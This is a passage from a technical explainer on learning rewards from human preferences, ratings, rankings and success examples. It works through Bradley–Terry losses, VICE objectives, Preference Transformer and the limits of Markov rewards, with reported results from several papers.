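$$-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)}\Big(\mu(1)\log\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu(2)\log\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]\Big)$$

The label $\mu$ records the person's answer. If they choose the first clip, $\mu(1)$ is 1 and $\mu(2)$ is 0. A tie sets both to 0.5, which pushes the two sums towards each other. The program discards the pair if the person answers "can't tell". In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the person chooses the first clip and 2.13 if they choose the second.

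People occasionally press the wrong key, and the plain formula gives these mistakes too much weight. If one clip's total is higher by 10, the formula puts the chance of a wrong choice at about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip adds 10 to the loss and distorts the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the rater answers at random 10% of the time. The example's probability of 0.88 becomes $0.9\times0.88+0.1\times0.5$, or about 0.84. The predicted chance of any answer then never falls below 0.05, so no single answer can add more than 3.0 to the loss.

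### What one comparison changes

The person judges a whole clip, but training has to divide that judgement among the steps. If the person chooses the first clip, the derivative of the plain loss is $-(1-\hat P)$ with respect to the reward of each step in the first clip, and $+(1-\hat P)$ with respect to the reward of each step in the second. Training moves rewards against the derivative, so in the example each step of the chosen clip gets an upward push of 0.12 and each step of the other clip gets a downward push of 0.12. If the person had chosen the second clip, the pushes would have been 0.88 in the opposite directions, so surprising answers change the model more.

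A clip of a simulated robot contains 15 to 60 steps. If Hopper hops well for most of a clip and then falls, and the person prefers the other clip, training pushes down the predicted reward for the good hops as hard as for the fall. Only further comparisons can teach the network to reward the hops more than the fall, because good hops also appear in clips that people prefer. But the network's weights affect its predictions for every state, so the actual changes in reward are unequal and spread to similar states that nobody has judged.

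In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) tested how much this ambiguity matters. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to learn each action's *advantage*, or how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in that state. They then trained a policy to copy recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. One version weighted each action by its own estimated advantage. The other, PAWS, gave every action in a clip the same weight, based on the clip's total estimated advantage.

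With 500 comparisons, PAWS succeeded in 78% of attempts, averaged over ten simulated robot-arm tasks. The step-by-step version succeeded in 67% with one type of network and 63% with another. It did worse than PAWS as soon as clips were longer than one step, and most of the drop in performance had happened with clips of about 16 steps.

That is a drawback, but the data suited PAWS because the clips came from four policies of different skill, so a clip tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect weights for single actions to work better when clips mix good and bad actions, as with the falling Hopper. The preferences in this test came from a program. In a smaller test with ten human labellers, who each made 50 comparisons per task, PAWS opened a door 86% of the time, against 77% for the best alternative. On a button-pressing task, its lead was too small to be meaningful.

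Another approach is to get more information from each answer. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), the person gives a reason along with each choice.

### Choosing which clips to show

Most random pairs of clips would teach the model little. To find better ones, Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. They rescaled each model's output and used the average as the agent's reward. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had every model predict the person's choice, and sent the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, it would choose a pair for which the models put the chance that the person would prefer the first clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 over a pair for which all three put it at 0.5. Each model is unsure about the second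 pair, but they might all be right that its clips are equally good.

Christiano and colleagues call choosing pairs on which the models disagree a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. They would have preferred to choose pairs by estimating how much each answer would help the agent. The models can disagree about a pair because it shows something odd that has no bearing on the task, which may be one reason the method sometimes failed. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) still uses the same procedure, also with an ensemble of three models.

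### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, and hid that reward from the agent. They used it to measure how well the agent did and to generate *synthetic* answers, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. To prevent the agent from learning the goal some other way, they blacked out the score on the Atari screen and kept episodes running when a robot fell over.

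"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared 700 human answers with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones on eight simulated robot tasks. With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic answers, they did slightly better than with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on the four-legged Ant, where human answers did better because the raters were told to favour an upright posture.

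The seven Atari games were harder. The table compares agents trained on preferences with agents trained on the game's real score.

| Game | Result with synthetic answers |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | equal or close, with 3,300 answers |
| Seaquest, Qbert | close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | never equal, but with large improvements |
| Enduro | difficult to learn, as it was from the real score |

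On most games, training with 5,500 human answers gave similar or slightly worse results than training with the same number of synthetic answers. The results were often about as good as those from 40% fewer synthetic answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest several causes for the gap, including mistakes, disagreements between raters, and raters who worked at an uneven pace. In Enduro, a racing game, training with human answers worked better than training with the real score because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

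Qbert, in which the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, was the clear failure. With human answers, the agent never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues think the short clips may have been confusing to judge. The synthetic results support this, since with the program's answers the agent eventually came close to normal performance. The clips seem to have contained enough information for a perfect judge but been too short, at under two seconds, for a person to follow.

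The human results come from one run per task, while the synthetic results average three or five. The human results are good evidence that the method works with real people, but much weaker evidence about how human and synthetic answers compare on any one game.

### Scores instead of comparisons

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than scores, especially on the robot tasks, although the paper reports no figures for this. Scores do seem more informative, because if a person rated one clip 7 and another 2, the model would learn how far apart they are as well as which is better.

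They also ran a test in which consistency wasn't an issue, because a program supplied the exact total reward of each clip. The reward model learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied a great deal in size, so fitting the numbers was harder than predicting which was larger. On the Atari games, where the program had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

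People give comparisons more reliably than ratings, and comparisons also avoid the problem of scale. Recent methods that learn from ratings deal mainly with the scale problem.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) has people put each clip in an ordered class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The paper points out that a comparison yields only one bit of information, and that a person comparing two terrible clips can't say that both are terrible. Its method, R4, takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and compares the ranks with the ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, and the loss is their average, 0.67. The ranks are smooth approximations, so a small change in the rewards produces a small change in the loss. Because only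 the order matters, the scale of the rewards is no longer a problem.

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with an earlier rating method and three preference methods on six simulated tasks. R4 learned significantly faster than the other methods on three tasks and reached significantly higher returns on four. Each method got the same number of answers, although a comparison requires watching two clips and a rating only one. However, the simulated ratings followed the true return exactly, which people find hard to do. In a separate study, eight people gave 100 ratings per task. They chose to use between 4 and 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. R4 still did well with their ratings, but it was compared only with the earlier rating method, so the study doesn't show whether the same people would have taught the agent more by comparing clips.

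According to *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), the earlier rating method's loss ignores the order of the classes. The paper adds a second loss that treats ratings as numbers, so that 3 is closer to 4 than to 1, and learns how much weight to give each loss during training. With 2,000 synthetic ratings on each of six simulated tasks, the combination consistently beat the earlier method. It also beat training on the true reward, but only with a suitable number of classes, which varied by task and which a user wouldn't know in advance.

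### Rankings of several images

A person or program can also rank several items at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the items, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If three clips have total rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0}\approx0.84\times0.73\approx0.62$$

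With two clips, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, to rank three, four or five still images of a simulated robot task. They trained the reward model either with Plackett–Luce or by splitting each ranking into pairs and using Bradley–Terry. Every method in the table received four sets of images per round of training. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

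| Feedback | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Rankings of 3, 4 and 5 (Plackett–Luce) | 74, 86, 81 | 40, 48, 54 | 22, 41, 26 |
| Rankings of 3, 4 and 5 (split into pairs) | 83, 84, 89 | 44, 52, 47 | 36, 45, 7 |
| True reward | 86 | 100 | 88 |

Longer rankings showed no clear advantage over single pairs, even though a ranking of five images contains ten pairwise comparisons and so should teach the model much more. Many of the averages have standard errors of 10 to 20 percentage points, and no difference between Plackett–Luce and the split rankings remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that some ranking length did well on each task, but the best length differed between tasks, and they identified it only after seeing the results.

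### Clips or single frames?

Still images were enough for opening a drawer because an image shows how far the drawer is open. Katkuri and colleagues chose tasks where progress was visible in a still image and made the robot transparent so that it didn't block the view. They had trouble with tasks that involved grasping.

Christiano and colleagues tested single frames on robot tasks that consist mostly of movement, cutting each clip to one step and keeping the number of comparisons at 700. The agents did much worse, and matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. A program judged the frames in this test, so the results were worse because comparing two single steps gives the model less information than comparing two clips, even when the judge is perfect. Human judges would also have trouble because they can't see movement in a still picture.

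When people rated the clips, longer ones were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Raters needed some time just to understand what a clip showed, however short it was. For longer clips, the time they needed grew in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true, so they chose clips of one to two seconds.

Taranovic and colleagues' experiments seem to contradict this, because the step-by-step version worked best with one-step clips. But the experiments kept the total amount of footage roughly constant, with 10,000 comparisons for 64-step clips and 20,000 for 32-step clips. By the same rule, one-step clips would need 640,000 comparisons, which only a program could supply.

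### Where the clip ends

The Bradley–Terry formula adds up the rewards within a clip and ignores what would happen next. Suppose the reward is minus the distance to a goal. In one clip, the robot's distance falls from 5 to 1 in steps of 1, and in the other it rises from 1 to 5 in the same steps. Both clips total −15, so the formula predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either, but nearly anyone would prefer the robot that is approaching the goal. To fit that preference, the reward model has to reward moving closer as well as being close. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only what they saw in the clip, which reduces the problem if raters can manage it.

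*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) changes the formula instead. It adds to each clip's total an estimate of the return that would follow the last step, on the assumption that people roughly extrapolate the behaviour they are watching. It also uses no reward model. If 88% of answers favour the first clip, inverting the formula gives a difference of 2 between the clips, and the algorithm uses that difference to update the policy directly.

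Their analysis also gives a reason for clips of medium length. For clips of $L$ steps and a total of $N$ steps of footage, the error in estimating how good a policy is has, with probability $1-\delta$, an upper limit of

$$\frac{\sqrt{L\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{(1-\gamma)\,\sqrt{N}}\;+\;\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The first term grows with $L$ because longer clips mean fewer comparisons from the same footage. The second shrinks with $L$ because the judge's guess about the future, which can be wrong by up to $\nu$, matters less after a longer clip. With $\gamma=0.99$, lengthening clips from 5 to 50 steps reduces the second term from $0.96\nu$ to $0.61\nu$ but roughly triples the first. In simulation, the best clip length increased with the amount of footage, as the formula predicts.

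On three simulated robot tasks, SP3O beat three other algorithms that use no reward model when episodes were longest and the clip length was suitable. SP3O needs far more answers than Christiano's method, and Assmus and colleagues didn't compare the two. With episodes of 1,000 steps and clips of 20, each policy update used 2,250 pairs, and a simulated judge gave 50 answers for each pair. A reward model makes most of these answers unnecessary because the agent can keep using the model between answers.

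### Starting from a rough reward

The standard formula and loss remain in use, for example in *PrefO2O* (2026), which also lets the person express indifference. Much of the recent work tries to get more out of a limited number of answers. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, begin with a rough reward $r^0$ and use preferences only to learn a correction $r'$:

$$\hat r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

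The rough reward $r^0$ can be a simple formula, such as minus the distance from the gripper to the object, or it can come from a language model or IRL. The sum of $r^0$ and the correction replaces $\hat r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula. In tests on two simulated tasks, including pressing a button, agents trained on rough rewards alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while those trained on the corrected reward reached 100%. They reached 100% even when Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the rough reward, because the correction takes $r^0$ as an input and can learn to undo the reversal.

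The rough reward also reduces the harm from wrong answers. When 10% of the answers on the button task were wrong, a standard preference method succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 99% with a hand-written rough reward. With 15% wrong, the figures were 2% and 46%. These experiments used a formula that didn't account for random answers, so they don't show how many of the failures Christiano's 10% allowance would have prevented.

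Cao and colleagues then transferred policies from simulation to a real robot arm. On the hardest task, picking up a block, the policy trained with a rough reward succeeded 95% of the time after 800,000 simulated steps, while PEBBLE, a widely used preference method from 2021, never succeeded. A program supplied the preferences for both. In a separate simulated task, opening a window, five volunteers gave 400 answers, and the agent again learned faster than with PEBBLE. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward above it as a guide, which people wouldn't have on a task without a known reward.

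## Must the task consist of reaching a state?

Photographs of a mug on a coaster work as success examples because the task meets two conditions. One look at the scene shows whether the mug is in place, and how it got there doesn't matter. Putting the cloth on the box and putting the book in any free slot also meet both conditions. So do two tasks that Singh and colleagues set a simulated arm, opening a cabinet door to 45 degrees and holding a tennis ball 20 centimetres above a table. A backflip doesn't meet the first condition, because one look can't show the whole movement, and opening a door gently doesn't meet the second, because it matters how the door is opened.

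A task that meets both conditions is defined by a set of success states. Its true reward is 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor below 1, the agent does best by reaching one of them in as few steps as possible, so this reward ranks routes only by length.

### At every step, at one step, or at least once

Even when the task is to reach a state, it matters when the agent should be there and for how long. A unicyclist has to stay upright the whole time, but a basketball has to go through the hoop only once. Fu and colleagues, who developed VICE, treat success as an event that may or may not happen at each step, and they define three objectives:

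- ALL means that the event happens at every step. Their examples are balancing on a unicycle and keeping a self-driving car from colliding. Carrying a full tray across a room is similar.
- AT means that the event happens at one given step. It suits a robot that has to be in a certain position when the episode ends, such as a vacuum cleaner that must be back on its charger by six o'clock.
- ANY means that the event happens at least once before the end. Ringing a doorbell fits, and so does throwing a ball into a basket. Fu and colleagues expect ANY to be more widely useful than AT.

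The mug, cloth and book tasks fit ANY most naturally, but the other two objectives also work because the result lasts once the robot has achieved it.

To calculate each objective, the program works backwards from the end of the episode. Let $e_t=1$ mean that the event happens at step $t$. Let $Q(s_t,a_t)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the agent meets the objective from step $t$ onwards, and let $V(s)=\log\int e^{Q(s,a)}\,da$ be the matching quantity for a state before the agent has picked an action. The equation for ALL is

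$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\log p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)+\log\mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\!\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big]$$

and the equation for ANY is

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\log\Big(p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)+p(e_t=0\mid s_t,a_t)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\!\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big]\Big)$$

Without the logarithms, these equations are rules of probability. Under ALL, the agent has to succeed now and at every later step, so the probabilities multiply. Under ANY, it can succeed now or, failing that, later. AT uses the ALL equation but includes the term $\log p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)$ only at the chosen step.

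The objectives can rank the same two attempts in opposite orders. Suppose that each attempt lasts three steps:

| Attempt | Chance of success at each step | ALL | AT the second step | ANY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| One close approach | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.919 |

Under ALL, the steady attempt is about fourteen times better. Under AT and ANY, the close approach wins.

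An agent that receives $\log p(\text{success}\mid s)$ at every step, as agents trained on goal classifiers usually do, is already optimizing for ALL. This is harmless for the mug, but for the basketball it could teach the robot to hold the ball as close to the hoop as its arm can reach, because a thrown ball spends almost all its time away from the hoop.

The equations also have a flaw when an action's outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose an action leads half the time to certain success and half the time to a success probability of 0.0001. The logarithm of the average probability is −0.69, but the average of the logarithms is −4.6. The equations use the first figure, so a rare disaster hardly counts against an action, and Fu and colleagues warn that this produces risk-seeking behaviour. They derive a second version of each objective that averages the logarithms over what actually happens,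 which is better suited to environments that involve chance.

They compared ALL and ANY on two simulated tasks. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to go to a goal position, and Lobber, a robot arm, had to throw a block to a goal position. They calculated the probability of success with a hand-written formula, so errors in a learned classifier could not affect the results. This probability fell with distance from the goal. The table gives distances from the goal over five trials, with the spread in parentheses.

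| Task and distance | ANY | ALL | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, average | 1.35 (0.20) | 1.33 (0.16) | 8.95 (5.37) |
| HalfCheetah, minimum | 0.97 (0.46) | 2.01 (0.48) | 5.41 (2.67) |
| Lobber, average | 0.61 (0.12) | 0.59 (0.11) | 0.93 (0.01) |
| Lobber, minimum | 0.25 (0.20) | 0.36 (0.21) | 0.91 (0.01) |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the agent's minimum distance to the target is much smaller with ANY than with ALL. The HalfCheetah figures can't support this as printed. ALL has a minimum of 2.01 and an average of 1.33, but a minimum can't be larger than the average of the same distances. Either the published table contains a mistake or the researchers measured the two distances in different ways. The Lobber figures agree with the conclusion, but the gap of 0.11 is smaller than the spread between trials. In their tests of VICE with learned classifiers, the two objectives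 gave almost the same final distances. The equations are a better reason than these experiments for matching the objective to the task.

With ANY, the policy keeps trying to cause the event after it has happened, because the current state doesn't record that it has. This doesn't matter if the episode ends there, but otherwise a robot meant to ring a doorbell once would keep ringing it. Fu and colleagues' remedy is to track the probability that the event has already happened and give it to the policy along with the current state, so the agent needs a memory even for a task as simple as doing something once.

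### What the final state leaves out

Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks for *Task Success is not Enough*. In many of the videos, a gripper reaches the goal in a way that nobody would want. In one, the robot hands a person scissors points first. In another, it forces a cabinet door open and may damage the hinge.

Success examples can teach a robot to hand over scissors handle first, because the last frame shows which way the points face. The person only has to photograph scissors arriving that way. Success examples can't teach the robot to open a cabinet door gently, because a cabinet it has forced open looks the same, at least until the hinge breaks. Guan and colleagues note that such damage may not be noticeable straight away.

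Things like energy use and wear don't show in a photograph either. If a designer can measure them, they can subtract a penalty from the reward, as in the HIL-SERL system, which had a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements. But the designer then has to write part of the reward by hand, which success examples were supposed to make unnecessary, and decide, for example, how many points to subtract for a scratched table.

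Video clips do show how the robot carries out the task. Guan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4V, a 2023 model that interprets images, could criticise a robot's behaviour from up to 30 frames of each video. It found 69% of the undesirable events that people had listed, and 62% of its criticisms were valid. Most of the invalid ones described things that weren't in the video. Newer models would probably do better. The researchers also had the model compare pairs of attempts, and recommend comparisons for qualities that are hard to put into words. If several attempts all open the door, picking the least forceful one is easier than defining how much force is too much.

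Clips don't show everything, though. The standard simulated robot tasks penalise large torques (twisting forces in the joints), but Christiano and colleagues point out that a person watching the robot can't see them. Neither comparing clips nor taking photographs will capture this penalty, so a designer has to add it separately.

In robotics too, most studies of manipulation still judge a robot by whether it reached a target state, according to *Eval-Actions* (2026). *RoboGrade* (2026) goes beyond the final state, with about 2,300 recordings of real robots on which annotators marked harmful events, how severe they were, and how often the robot had to retry. A running measure of progress doesn't solve the problem because, as *Shades of Success* (2026) observes, such measures track how an attempt advances towards the goal and not how the robot carries it out. For example, a robot that scratches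 the table by dragging a mug across it still makes steady progress towards the coaster.

### Going somewhere and running

The ant in the VICE experiments had to reach a spot three metres away. Like the mug task, this task is defined by its end state, so the ant could shuffle, hop or roll there. Running with a particular gait is different, because no single frame shows the task completed. If a person supplies pictures of a robot in mid-stride, an agent can match them without running by holding a mid-stride pose.

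One reply is to include speed in the state. The states of simulated robots usually contain velocities as well as positions, so a single state can show that a robot is moving forward at two metres per second, and ALL requires this at every step. This reply is right, within limits, and the usual rewards for simulated running work in much this way, giving points at each step for forward speed.

But if speed is all that matters, a one-line formula is enough and nobody needs examples. People would want to supply examples for the style of the gait, and those are hard to get because they must be realistic states of a robot that is already running. Even for Hopper, one of the simplest simulated robots, a state has 11 numbers, and the joint angles and speeds must be physically compatible. Nobody can put a robot into such a state by hand, as they can with a mug, and a photograph contains no speeds.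 In practice the examples would come from something that already runs, for instance from motion capture of an animal, and such a recording is a demonstration. Fu and colleagues also conclude from the mathematics that learning the event requires full demonstrations if the expert causes it at every step, as ALL assumes.

A set of good frames also doesn't specify their order. Suppose a stride has four phases, A, B, C and D, and the examples are still pictures of each. A robot that runs forwards goes through A, B, C, D. One that runs backwards goes through D, C, B, A, and one that rocks between A and B goes nowhere. Every frame of all three matches one of the examples. VICE would discourage the rocking, because the scores of A and B fall when the agent spends too much time in them. But the backward runner would keep its high scores, because it visits all four phases equally often.

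Velocities show the direction of a movement, since a leg swinging forwards in phase A has to reach phase B next. Several consecutive frames also show it. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues' reward model received the last four frames for each reward. But velocities and short runs of frames show only what happens immediately next. A robot that alternates hops with flips passes through much the same states as one that does ten hops and then ten flips, and no collection of single states can distinguish the two routines.

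### Holding a pose

A body position that the robot only has to hold is a proper target for a reward on single images. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid this way without any success photographs. They used CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and sentences into lists of numbers so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. The person writes one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". At each step the reward is the cosine of the angle between the sentence's list $\mathbf{l}$ and the current image's list $\mathbf{x}$:

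$$R(s)=\frac{\mathbf{l}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{l}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}$$

One of the researchers then watched 100 attempts per pose. An attempt counted as a success if the robot was in the pose for at least half of the steps.

| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg, arms crossed | 0% each |

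The failures aren't evidence against using poses as targets. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible, and that CLIP couldn't tell crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. The quality of the image model mattered a great deal, since kneeling succeeded only with the largest of four CLIP models. The simulation's appearance also mattered. Kneeling succeeded 36% of the time with the original colours and camera, 91% with more realistic colours, and 100% with a better camera angle as well.

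Rocamonde and colleagues used only tasks with a goal state, and suggested replacing images with video for other tasks. That would have been difficult at the time. *ViSTa Dataset* (2024) tested whether vision-language models could follow tasks with several ordered steps, and found that they recognised objects well but struggled with the order of the steps.

### A single backflip

Christiano and colleagues used preferences to teach several behaviours that have no end state. Hopper learned from the 900 comparisons to do a backflip, land upright and do it again. HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. In Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with the other cars instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background disrupted this. No true reward exists for these behaviours, so the evidence is the researchers'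 judgement and the videos they published.

In the robot tasks, the reward model assigned a reward to one state and action at a time, just as a goal classifier scores one state at a time. Only the person watched the clips, which could show a whole flip. The model could still reward a backflip because the state includes speeds, so it could give reward for spinning backwards in the air. OpenAI's hand-written backflip reward is also built around backward roll. A robot that collects this reward for long enough has done a flip.

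Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, taught Hopper a backflip by another route. They began with one video of a flip. People then looked at 0.3-second clips of the agent next to the corresponding clips of the video and rated their similarity from 1 to 5, and a network learned to predict the ratings. The agent's goal was to maximise

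$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}S(v_t,o_t)$$

where $v_t$ is frame $t$ of the video, $o_t$ is the agent's state and action at the same moment, and $S$ is the predicted similarity. The clock supplies the order that a loose set of frames lacks, because the upside-down frame earns points only when its turn comes. The drawback is that the person needs a recording of the whole movement. It doesn't have to be a recording of the same robot, however, and a YouTube video of a person doing a backflip also worked.

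### Two rotations in one jump

A reward that depends only on the current state and action is called a *Markov reward*. It can reward Hopper for spinning, but it can't easily reward a particular number of spins per jump. For example, Hopper might rotate once in each of two jumps in one clip, and twice in a single jump in another. If every backward rotation earns about the same reward, the two clips have nearly equal totals, even if the person always prefers the second. Halfway through a rotation, the robot's position and speed may not show whether this is its first or second rotation since take-off.

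Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, tried exactly this task. Their reward model is a transformer, the kind of network that language models use, and it reads the clip from its beginning up to the current step. Each reward $\hat r_t$ can therefore depend on everything that has happened so far. The network also gives each step a weight $w_t$, so that a fall can count for more than an ordinary stride. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 0 is then

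$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]=\frac{\exp\sum_t w^1_t\,\hat r^1_t}{\exp\sum_t w^1_t\,\hat r^1_t+\exp\sum_t w^0_t\,\hat r^0_t}$$

If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. During reinforcement learning, the program gives the network the last 100 steps and uses only the latest $\hat r_t$ as the reward.

Hopper learned to rotate twice in one jump from 300 comparisons, in three rounds of 100. An agent with a Markov reward failed to learn this. Kim and colleagues say this is because the reward must account for the number of rotations. They report no success rates for this test. Their two reward models were also different kinds of network, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Still, the failure is what one would expect from the argument about counting.

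Even when people compare whole clips, the method may still be limited to scoring single states. The person can take the whole clip into account, but a reward model that can't do so can only fit the person's choice with a sum of scores for separate moments.

Kim and colleagues also measured the effect of history on standard tasks, with policies that learned from fixed sets of recorded behaviour. They compared the Markov reward, their own model and an LSTM, an older kind of network that also reads the clip in order. The researchers gave the human preferences themselves, and a program generated the synthetic ones. Each cell shows the result with human preferences first, then with synthetic ones. Results are success rates for the robot arm and, for the other tasks, scores on a scale where an expert gets 100. All are averaged over eight runs per task.

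| Tasks | Markov reward | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 20 and 26 | 24 and 39 | 49 and 50 | 59 |
| Hopper and Walker | 62 and 80 | 71 and 86 | 84 and 80 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 73 and 77 | 69 and 73 | 75 and 78 | 79 |

On the Hopper and Walker tasks, the Markov reward did about as well as Preference Transformer when a program supplied the preferences, but much worse when people did. A Markov reward can reproduce the program's choices because the program adds up a reward for each step, which people apparently don't do.

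The maze results are harder to interpret. Preference Transformer had a large lead there even with synthetic preferences, so part of its advantage must come from something other than matching the way people judge. Access to history doesn't guarantee a better reward either. The LSTM also had it, but gained little in the maze with human preferences and did worse than the Markov reward on the robot arm. Some disagreements between people and the program also have nothing to do with history. In one pair of clips, the program favored the clip in which the ant was closer to the goal but lying on its back. The current state shows that the ant is on its back, but the program's reward ignored this.

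### Putting the memory in the state

A reward that depends on history also causes problems for the policy. If the second rotation earns more than the first, a policy that receives only the current state can't distinguish the two. In principle, the policy should have the same memory as the reward. Kim and colleagues tried a small version of this by giving the policy the previous step's predicted reward as an extra input. Preference Transformer's overall score fell from 49 to 38 in the maze and from 84 to 77 for Hopper and Walker. They suspect the cause was the learning algorithm's settings, which its developers had tuned for policies without memory. One extra number is also a poor summary of the past, so the test is weak evidence about better forms of memory.

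The simplest remedy is to add the missing fact to the state. Suppose the robot's software counts the rotations since the last take-off. "Upright, on the ground, count of two" is then a state like any other. A goal classifier can learn it from success examples, a Markov reward model can learn it from comparisons, and the policy can check the count in mid-air. For the cabinet door, the extra number could be the greatest force applied to the handle so far.

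This helps both methods equally, but the designer has to know in advance what to record. That is harder with success examples, because the designer can't tell from them that something is missing, whereas a rater watching clips can at least object to what the robot is doing. Recording everything doesn't solve the problem. Even with only ten possible states at each step, ten steps have ten billion possible histories, and nobody can collect examples or comparisons for more than a tiny fraction of them.

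### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The double backflip raises the general question of which tasks a Markov reward can express. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this question in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as an ordering of policies from better to worse, and as an ordering of whole runs of behaviour. For each of the three, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

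Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions. The agent should use each action in exactly one state, so it may take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state, because the two policies take different actions there. Taking action 1 in both states is then optimal as well, although it breaks the rule. A Markov reward can't rule this out while keeping both acceptable policies optimal, because it rewards each choice separately and the rule depends on the two choices together.

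Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The agent's position doesn't show which way it has been moving, so the reward can't depend on whether it has turned. If the state included the last move, the designer could reward the agent for repeating it.

This result matters less in practice if the designer would be happy with any acceptable policy. The designer can then choose one, such as always moving left, and reward it. The agent will always move in the same direction, as intended. The theorem causes trouble when the designer wants to leave the choice open, or when the ranking of the other behaviours also matters.

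Rankings matter for learning from preferences because comparing clips amounts to ordering runs of behaviour. Abel and colleagues describe an agent that should reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reach an intermediate point within twenty. A person could apply this rule to pairs of clips without contradicting themselves. But even when answers are perfectly consistent, there may be no Markov reward that would produce them.

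Abel and colleagues also found such tasks by random sampling. They generated small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each measurement. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had a reward when the acceptable policies had to beat all the others but didn't have to tie for best. Real tasks aren't random sets of policies, so these results don't show how often a designer would run into the problem. For small environments, Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

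*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three kinds of task that designers are more likely to care about: tasks with several objectives, tasks in which the agent should avoid risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, opening a door quickly without straining the hinge has two objectives, and a robot that must always be able to return to its charger has a modal task.

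### Answers from language models

Training a language model involves a similar divide. A program can check whether the answer to a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, and the result can serve as the reward. For qualities that no program can check, such as the tact of a condolence letter, developers ask people which of two letters is better. Guan and colleagues distinguish tasks such as Go and theorem proving, whose rules a person can list in full, from tasks whose requirements nobody can list.

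A language model's state is the text so far, so the finished answer contains every step that led to it. But if a checker uses only the last line, a correct number gets the full reward even when the working above it is faulty.

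## Is the learned reward sparse or dense?

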